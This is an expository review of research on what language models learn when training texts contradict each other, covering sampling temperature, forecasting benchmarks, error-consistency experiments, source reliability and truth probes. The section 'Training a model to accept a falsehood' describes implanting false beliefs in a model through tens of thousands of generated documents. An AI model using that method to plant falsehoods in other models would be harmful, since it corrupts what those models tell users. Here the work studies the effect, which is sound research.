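The claim that errors scatter matters because a model can then give better answers than most of its sources. Suppose 60% of the sources on some question give the right answer and 40% share a single error. At a temperature of 1, a model that matches these proportions is no more accurate than its sources. At a temperature of 0.1, each probability is proportional to its tenth power:

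0.6^10 / (0.6^10 + 0.4^10) = 0.00605 / (0.00605 + 0.000105) ≈ 0.98

The model now gives the right answer about 98% of the time. But if 40% of the sources are right and 60% share the same error, then by the same calculation the model repeats that error about 98% of the time.

| What the sources write | Right answers at temperature 1 | Right answers at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% share one error | 60% | 98% |
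| 40% right, 60% share one error | 40% | 2% |
| 20% right, 80 different errors at 1% each | 20% | Almost 100% |
| 20% right, 30% share one error, 50 other errors at 1% each | 20% | 2% |

As the third row shows, the truth has to be more common than any single error, but it doesn't have to be in the majority. In the last row, the sources are right just as often, but one mistake is common enough to reverse the result.

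Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the helpful version with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of online games, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. The models received the moves and the result, but no board, rules or information about who played well. They then rated each model in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

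At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Beginners make different blunders from one another, and a low temperature removes most of them. For the model trained on the weakest players, the average estimated chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but most of this gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

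This result depends partly on the sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each source is equally likely to have written about any given case, a model that matches them perfectly can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The model learned the distribution of moves in training, and sampling at a lower temperature turned that distribution into something like a vote.

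The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' moves are less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves played from positions common enough to measure. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a vote can't remove those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

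Abreu and colleagues reproduced the effect with factual statements. Each of 100 simulated sources stated only 20% of the facts correctly and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

But people often make the same errors. The knuckle myth has spread because people copy it from one another, and TruthfulQA contains hundreds of questions about errors of this kind. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, and they propose a different way for a model to surpass its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, the text on each subject will come mainly from those who understand it. In their simulation, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough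 sources and they rarely wrote about facts they didn't know.

For two sources, the condition is that whichever is more accurate on a question also tends to write more about it. This seems true of tax law and organic chemistry, but much less true of goldfish, diets or politics, which many people write about without knowing much. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for technical subjects but poor for popular ones. Experiments that train models on corpora with known shares of right and wrong answers test the premise more directly.

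### Forecasting events after the training data end

A model's training data doesn't contain the outcomes of events that happened after the data was collected, so forecasting those events looks like a good test of whether the model has learned how the world works.

Several AI systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

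Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch points out that the superforecasters' predictions are two years old and that the newer systems answered entirely different questions. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

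A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving humans and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

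It is less clear how much of this success comes from understanding events. On ForecastBench, systems could see the market price for many questions, which is a kind of common opinion about the future. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on the site had done worse than the price they received, and that none had done better by a statistically convincing margin. But the superforecasters hadn't either, so failing to beat a market doesn't prove that a system merely copied it.

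Copying prices can't explain the results on ForecastBench's other questions, which ask about time series such as economic data. In early results on these questions, seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters. But the institute says language models may have an advantage there because such questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often similar things happened before.

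*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares models with outside forecasts on 4,974 questions, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The best model alone scored about 25% worse than the outside forecasts. Combining models with those forecasts improved on the forecasts alone by about 3%, so the models added a little information of their own.

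Nobody has measured how much of this skill comes from next-token training. The leading systems also use search, several models and further training, so their results support only a rough estimate of how much each part contributes. A direct test would be to ask a base model about events after its training data ends, without access to search or market prices.

Most of the background knowledge must come from pretraining, because later stages use far less text. Recent news can't come from pretraining, so systems have to search for it. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves current information on each, and combines the forecasts of several models.

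Much of the calibration comes from training on real outcomes. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), such training reduced a model's average calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that forecasting training also improved calibration on other kinds of questions. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained with rewards based on real outcomes forecast better than a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family without that training.

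The specialised software around the model may be contributing less than it did. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. These general models have also had extensive post-training, so their progress can't be credited to next-token prediction alone.

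## What a model learns when its training texts contradict each other

Researchers who write the contradictory training texts themselves can control how many texts support each side and whether the errors agree with one another. This lets them test the claim that training favours the truth because errors differ from one another.

### Random errors and false rules

For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one in the same format, so neither frequency nor style reveals which is correct.

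The experiment compares random errors with coherent ones. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. With random errors, a program changes a step to something plausible but wrong, such as 2x + 11, and makes an unrelated mistake in the next problem. With coherent errors, the program applies the same false rule to every problem of that type. If it always expands a(b + c) as ab + c, for instance, it gets 2x + 5 here. A model can learn this false rule just as it learns the true one, but it has to memorise random errors one by one.

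The paper's title comes from this difference. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to finding a shorter encoding of the text, so training might favour the truth whenever the errors are harder to compress than the truth. The current version keeps this idea only as motivation, because Krestnikov's own tests did not support it.

### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

The usual test for a preference compares the probabilities a model assigns to the right solution and to one wrong solution. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, assigned the right solution a higher probability than a random error 87.4% of the time. This score doesn't establish a preference for the truth, because a model without one could score even higher.

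The program could have made about 12 random errors in a typical problem. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the 12 errors, or about 0.04 each. The right solution is then more probable than any wrong one it is compared with, although the model has only copied the proportions in the corpus.

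Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have made:

share = P(right solution) / [P(right solution) + Σ P(each possible error)]

For the model in this example, the summed share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%, and it stays at 50% however many errors there are. A share above 50% means the model gives right solutions a probability higher than their frequency.

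One experiment shows how large the distortion can be. For each problem, it picked one of several false rules at random. When the number of rules rose from one to two, the pairwise score of the smallest models jumped from 47% to 79%, but the summed share stayed at 48%. The first version of the paper treated this jump as evidence for the compression idea.

### A modest preference over scattered errors

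On the main corpus, the two measures gave these results.

| Parameters | Pairwise score, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the largest model assigns 59.0% of the summed probability to correct solutions. This is 9 percentage points more than their frequency in the corpus, while the pairwise score suggests a lead of 37 points.

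Small models spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters that had trained only on correct solutions gave them 64.1% of the summed probability, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million. The main corpus therefore provides no evidence that models with fewer than 86 million parameters favour truth, although a small preference could be hidden. On a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 57.6% to 59.4% for models with at least 12 million parameters.

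When the errors followed one false rule, the share never rose above 50%. Krestnikov attributes the remaining gap to length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and so had fewer tokens to predict. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The models thus showed no preference for true algebra over a false algebra that was equally common and consistent.

The kind of error also affected what the models wrote. Each model attempted 500 problems by always choosing the most probable next character, and algebra software checked the answers. The models with 86 million parameters got 52.8% right when the errors in their training texts were random, but 35.5% when the errors followed a false rule. This gap doesn't require a preference for truth, since random errors are spread across many different answers, and always choosing the most probable text then favours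 the right one.

Models also failed to favour truth over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme in which France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on an equal mix of original and altered text, the models favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each original had only one altered counterpart.

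### Errors that a model can predict

If compression explained the preference for truth, models should give the truth more probability when the false rule takes more space to store. Krestnikov tested this with a false rule that adds a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. Lengthening the table from 1 number to 64 did not raise the summed share of the right solutions, which fell from 55.6% to 51.3% in the models with 86 million parameters.

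Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. In the corpus for larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), each wrong solution again contained one error, but the method of choosing that error varied.

| How the corpus chose the error | Summed share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem, added together | 47.6–49.2% |
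| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

A model can easily learn to look up a single digit, and in that case the right answer's share fell well below 50%. But this doesn't show that the chosen error was more probable than the right answer. When Krestnikov compared only those two in a model with 474 million parameters, the right answer had 65.1% of the probability. Much of the probability that didn't go to the right answer went to errors that the corpus had not chosen for that problem, which may only reflect more uncertainty in the model's arithmetic. The experiment saved only ratios of probabilities, so testing that explanation would require running it again.

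The pattern for consistent rules has an exception when the table contains a single number. The false rule was then about as simple as a rule can be, but the correct solutions still had a share of 55.6% in the models with 86 million parameters and 62.6% in those with 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but notes that this rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps the correct steps count as evidence against the false one.

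Another result supports this, but only tentatively, because Krestnikov did not measure the summed share in that case. When the false solutions included checks that linked them to other kinds of problem, the pairwise score for the right solutions rose from about 50% to between 60% and 71%. This matters because real falsehoods are seldom self-contained. For example, a corpus with many texts about a flat Earth also mentions time zones and flight times that don't fit them.

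Other researchers need to replicate these experiments, which come from one author. The largest model has about 3 billion parameters, and most of the texts are mathematics written by a program. The network's design may also affect the results. Against random errors, an older GPT-2-type model with 413 million parameters reached a share of only 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a newer type of almost the same size.

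### When one side has more texts

Consistent errors and scattered errors have very different effects when the training data contains unequal numbers of correct and false solutions. When a single false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, Krestnikov's smallest models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. A model that matched the proportions exactly would always rank the false solution first, so these figures are not evidence that the models resist falsehood.

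Random errors that differ from one another do less harm than their share of the corpus would suggest. With four different random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20% of the corpus, but the models with 86 million parameters gave them 36.1% of the summed probability. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 31.4%. This result comes from only two training runs.

As in the earlier calculations, a true minority view does better when the majority disagree with each other than when they all make the same error, as they do with imitative falsehoods.

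### Formal style and good spelling

Outside such experiments, texts that contradict each other usually differ in style too. To test whether style matters, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of details, such as birth dates and universities. They then wrote five short biographies from each set, using one style for the first set and another for the second. For example, newspaper-style texts might give one birth date for Olivia Hamilton, and novel-style texts another.

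They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on these biographies and checked which version it assigned a higher probability in a short, simple sentence. Each side had only one version of the facts, so this comparison avoids the flaw Krestnikov identified.

| Conflicting styles | How often the model favoured the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
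| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The results behind these averages varied widely by type of fact. The newspaper's version beat the novel's in 80.1% of cases for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. The preference was just as strong when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it did not come from a similarity between the training texts and the test sentences. Within one family of models, the preference grew with model size.

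Li and colleagues trace the model's preference for newspapers over novels to agreement among texts, though this preference will often favour the truth. They invented two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other about a set of people. For some of these people, they added texts that mostly supported the first group. The model then also favoured the first group's claims about other people, for whom they had added no texts. When the added texts supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither.

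The same method removed the preference for newspaper style when the additional texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed it when nine out of ten supported the novels.

If pretraining works the same way, models favour a style because texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. This helps when most writers are right, but when most repeat a myth, the careful texts that reject it would disagree with the rest, and a model might learn to discount them. Li and colleagues only further trained existing models on invented data, so the strength of the effect in pretraining remains unknown.

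### Learning which sources are reliable

A model may also learn how reliable a source is. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with two invented sources, each identified only by a random string of letters. The sources stated whom various aliases stood for, for example that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra. Other texts contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers were always consistent with the reliable source's statements and never with the unreliable source's. If the reliable source had said that xyz was Cleopatra, for instance, the answers described xyz as a queen.

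The researchers then trained the model further on new aliases from both sources, this time without questions and answers. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the aliases from the reliable source. The difference was small but clear across 20 training runs. Nothing in the new texts showed which source was right, so the earlier training must have changed how much the model absorbed from each.

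A source's reputation could even outweigh the evidence. In one version of the experiment, the reliable source's statements were true 95% of the time and the unreliable source's were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false statements more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training contradicted those false statements and supported the true ones.

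The effect also has some unexplained features. It depended on word order, and on one test the model did better with aliases from a completely new source than with those from the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that, for a reliable source, learning a statement and learning the related answers change the model's parameters in similar directions. They found some evidence for this but did not settle the question, and they used only toy data.

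"Reliable" here still means that a source agrees with other training texts. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model by making false claims look consistently supported.

### Training a model to accept a falsehood

In all these experiments, the model had not previously learned the disputed facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder case of a finished chat model that had already learned the truth. For each of 24 false claims, another language model generated about 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

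Afterwards, the model applied most of the claims in tasks that did not mention them. The test tasks for the cake claim included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. All the documents were in English, but the model's answers matched the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The false claims were also hard to correct. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, its agreement with the claims fell only slightly. More reasoning did not consistently help either. One answer from Qwen3-32B, a smaller reasoning model, mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F. The model's reasoning switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth when the false claim was absurd and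 towards the falsehood when it was plausible.

The false claims typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. But these documents came together at the end of training and all supported the same claim, so the experiment doesn't show that so few could outweigh a much larger number of correct documents during pretraining.

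Plausibility had the largest effect on whether training implanted a claim. Training readily implanted invented details of recent events, and usually also technical falsehoods such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. It worked poorly for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. On most tests, the probability the model assigned to a claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked.

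This resistance protects against false claims only where the earlier training texts were right. The real law of gravity appears in a huge number of texts about physics and astronomy, so a claim that contradicts it also contradicts much else that the model has learned. If the earlier texts were consistently wrong, the model could resist a true claim in the same way.

Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the documents hardly mattered. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, which fits the preference for formal style. The documents were more effective when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. These results are compatible with models learning to trust some sources more than others, because all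 the documents here agreed and the model had no competing source to favour.

Training on a single falsehood can also make a model worse at judging whether other things are real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. After training on 10,000 documents about one false claim, a small model became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River.

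Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any claim as true without new training for each one. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a short statement of its claim in a fixed format. The model then tended to treat new claims as true when they were stated in the same format. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, it answered as if the claims were true 86% of the time after training on 10,000 claims and 65% after training on 100. The original model did so 9% of the time. The trained model abandoned claims more easily when challenged than models trained on one claim did.

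This resembles how a model learns to follow a reliable source. Each statement agreed with the document after it, so relying on the statement lowered the loss whether or not the claim was true.

### Documents that say they are false

People often write down a falsehood to reject it or make fun of it, so it matters whether a model trained on the text also learns the rejection. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document's purpose was to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's acceptance of blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones. A longer notice explaining exactly which parts were false didn't help with the plausible ones either. Yet models easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

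Next-token training may explain this. After the notice, the document keeps asserting the claim for hundreds of tokens, and training on each of them makes the model more likely to predict such assertions. A model could fit these documents by asserting the claim only after such a notice. But for plausible claims, the training also changed the model's answers when there was no notice.

One kind of label did prevent this. The researchers replaced the documents with example conversations, whose instructions said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the trained model answered without those instructions, it no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but didn't affect its ordinary answers.

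An article that debunks a myth argues against it throughout and usually states the correct answer, so many of its tokens push the model towards the truth. The results for labelled documents are more relevant to texts that repeat a false claim at length with only a brief disclaimer, such as a hoax that a website has kept online under a one-line correction.

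## Whether models represent truth internally, or only what is commonly said

Models trained on documents labelled as false could identify the documents as untrustworthy and still repeat plausible claims from them. A model's answers are therefore an incomplete guide to what it has learned. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the numbers a network computes while processing a statement, and these numbers differ between true and false statements. Researchers disagree about whether the difference reflects truth or something that usually goes with it, such as being widely believed.

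### Probes and truth directions

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

A probe is a simple classifier that sees only these activations and not the text. To build one, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record the activations at the end of each statement, where the network can draw on all the earlier tokens. Then they look for a direction in the space that separates the true statements from the false ones, called a truth direction. The simplest method is a subtraction:

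direction = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements)

The probe labels a new statement true if its activations lie far enough along this direction. None of this changes the model.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found such directions without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and used the fact that exactly one of them is true. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋, its training minimises

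[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from giving both statements 0.5. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. The wrong examples had little effect on the accuracy of most of the other models' answers.

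Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used very simple statements labelled true or false. In the two larger Llama 2 models they tested, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. They also changed the output of the 13-billion-parameter model by adding a truth direction, taken from statements about cities and their negations, to its activations for false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model 85% of the way towards treating those statements as it treated true ones.

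Marks and Tegmark also checked that these directions did not simply measure how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so negated statements like this one tend to be less probable when they are true. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements of this kind. But adding that probe's direction to the activations also changed the smaller model's true/false answers, by up to 70% of the full distance. The fact that a direction can change a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it represents truth. They also say that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed".

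### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

Sentences in a pretraining corpus aren't labelled as true or false, so we need an explanation for why a truth direction would form. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

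Their evidence from real text is the news corpus mentioned earlier, with 71,274 labelled events in 2,913 articles. The annotators marked 2.09% of the events as certainly false. If these were spread at random, both events would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.090%.

This is weaker support than it seems, because labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is labelled certainly false, although the sentence may well be true. The figures may therefore show mainly that denials tend to occur together. The link is also slight. On these figures, knowing whether one event is labelled false reduces uncertainty about whether another is by only about 0.0003 bits on average, although a long article contains many such clues.

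To study the effect of stronger clustering, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on four-token sequences such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British", which contain a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in a fixed share of the sequences and random in the rest.

Suppose 80% of the sequences are truthful and there are A possible attributes, where A is large. A model that doesn't know whether a sequence is truthful does best to give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and to spread the other 0.2 over all the attributes. A model that does know can be certain in the truthful sequences and has to guess only in the others. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, their average losses on the second attribute are:

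- without knowing: 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(A/0.2)
- knowing: 0.2 log₂ A

The difference is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats. It is almost the same with the 512 attributes of the main experiments, but those experiments used 99% truthful sequences, which reduces the difference to about 0.08 bits. A truth direction still formed, though a higher share of truthful sequences delayed it.

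The models learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches they memorised the correct attributes, and they predicted the correct second attribute even when the first one was wrong. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the models began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first one was wrong.

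In a simplified one-layer version, the mechanism works as follows.

1. The subject causes the network to retrieve the attribute it has memorised.
2. The attribute that is actually in the text makes a contribution of the opposite sign. If the two attributes match, they largely cancel.
3. The activations are therefore smaller overall after a match than after a mismatch.
4. A standard step called layer normalisation rescales all activations to the same overall size. After a match this magnifies the prediction of the second attribute, which makes the model more confident. It also makes true and false sequences separable by a single direction, which they were not before.

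The researchers don't expect to find exactly this mechanism in large models, but they tested some of its consequences in Llama-3-8B. When completing a sentence about the language someone speaks, the model gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after false sentences than after true ones. Moving its activations along the truth direction raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This fits the hypothesis, and it also shows that a truth direction can make a model less truthful, because recognising earlier statements in a text as false helps the model predict more falsehoods.

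### In the toy data, "true" means "frequent"

The main objection to reading this as a representation of truth is that the toy models had access only to frequency. They compare each attribute with the one they memorised, which is the one that most often follows the subject. If the designers had made "Rome" the usual attribute of France, the models would have developed the same mechanism and grouped "France, Paris" with the false sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly identify truth with the frequent attribute, and they describe the "truth" that pretrained models encode in similar terms, as consistency with the majority of the training examples.

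In the goldfish case, this mechanism would store "a few seconds" as the memorised answer and treat "months" as the mistake. The toy errors were also random. When errors instead followed a consistent false rule that was as common as the truth, models did not prefer the truth.

Clustering could still help a model answer correctly when most texts repeat the myth. If the texts that say "months" are also right about most other things, a model could learn to associate "months" with accurate texts, much as models learned to favour a reliable source.

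### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) suggests that models group writers into personas based on features their texts share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If accurate writers form one such persona, a model can infer from the context whether one of them is likely to be writing, and continue the text accordingly.

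Their first piece of evidence is a probe that predicted whether the model, Alpaca, would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only its activations on the question, before it had written any of the answer. The probe's accuracy was at most about 70%. This is a modest result, because Alpaca answered only 39% of the test questions truthfully, so always predicting a false answer would have been right about 61% of the time.

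They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions, which raised its truthfulness on the others from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Since the questions are about unrelated facts, the training must have changed something more general. That could be a persona or a habit that suits the test, such as answering "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

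Joshi and colleagues tested where personas come from in a small arithmetic experiment. They invented operators with two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and chose at random which meaning to call true. They then trained a model on equations produced by simulated writers, each identified by a token. When some writers mostly used the true meanings and another mostly used the false ones, the model could predict how a new writer would use an operator it had never seen that writer use. When each writer was right about different operators, the model's predictions followed no clear pattern.

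Chance decided which meanings were true, so the model can only have learned which writers agree with each other, as in the experiments on reliable sources. The account therefore explains how a model could represent the truth even where most texts are wrong, if accurate writers are recognisable as a group. But on this account, the model's only reason to treat that group differently from a group of conspiracy theorists is that doing so helps to predict each group's texts.

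### Negation, harder statements and unfamiliar wording

A direction that represents truth should also separate true from false statements when they contain "not". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that several early probes failed to do this. On a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, probes trained on other subjects labelled 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%. Burns and colleagues' method did little better than chance, mostly because its probes had learned to detect negation.

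Marks and Tegmark's suggested explanation is that some directions may represent close association, meaning that two things often appear together. Because Paris and France are closely associated, a probe that detects association would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, and so get the second one wrong.

More recent work finds that the result depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they mislabelled almost all negated statements. They labelled both kinds well only in the middle layers. The result also depends on the model's size and ability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth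 directions only in more capable models.

Truth is also easiest to detect in statements of simple fact. When a statement required counting several cities or doing arithmetic, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", Poulis and colleagues found that truth became detectable only in later layers and that the directions were much less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that these representations depend on how closely a statement superficially resembles familiar text, so corrupting its wording makes its truth harder to detect. If the directions represented truth in general, changes in wording should matter less.

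Poulis and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In all of them, probes could classify negated statements as true or false with almost perfect accuracy. Next-token training alone had therefore produced the information needed to judge these statements, whether or not the models' answers used it.

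### Claims on which the texts are wrong

Testing a probe on negated statements can rule out that it detects word association, but not that it detects common opinion, because most people also believe that Paris is not in Australia. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this problem is built into the method. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those are mostly statements that textbooks and educated people accept. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" would score just as well as one that detected truth.

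One way to separate truth from what is commonly said is to test claims that people believed in the past. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Charles Darwin's contemporaries accepted. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters and scored the claims on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. The outdated beliefs scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before the training. True claims that were also accepted then scored 0.86. The direction that separated what a character would have believed from what they would have rejected was almost at right angles to the truth direction.

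The truth direction therefore doesn't track what the character would say. But modern writers also reject the aether, so claims about it can't show whether the direction tracks truth or present-day opinion. The same claims would separate the two in a model trained on texts by writers who mostly accepted the aether.

Slocum and colleagues came closer to the right test by training models on generated documents containing false claims, which changed the texts but not the facts. Standard truth probes then classified the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. This is the best evidence so far that a truth direction tracks the claims in the training texts. However, probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from real facts could still do so for all but the most plausible claims. Those probes may have detected falsehood, or only some trace of the unusual training.

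The results best fit a direction that represents whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned. For capital cities and Spanish vocabulary, this is nearly the same as whether the statement is true, because the training texts are nearly always right. No experiment has yet shown that a truth direction in a pretrained model tracks the facts when most of the model's training texts contradict them.

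### Whether these representations are beliefs

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the first to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which isn't knowledge of any fact.

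Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the training task doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. Tracking the truth can be useful for many other goals, possibly including text prediction, so the question is largely empirical. They are more sceptical that probes can answer it. If an uncle's stock tips were always wrong, you could make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but your forecasts would not be his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe could extract the truth from a network even if the network doesn't use it.

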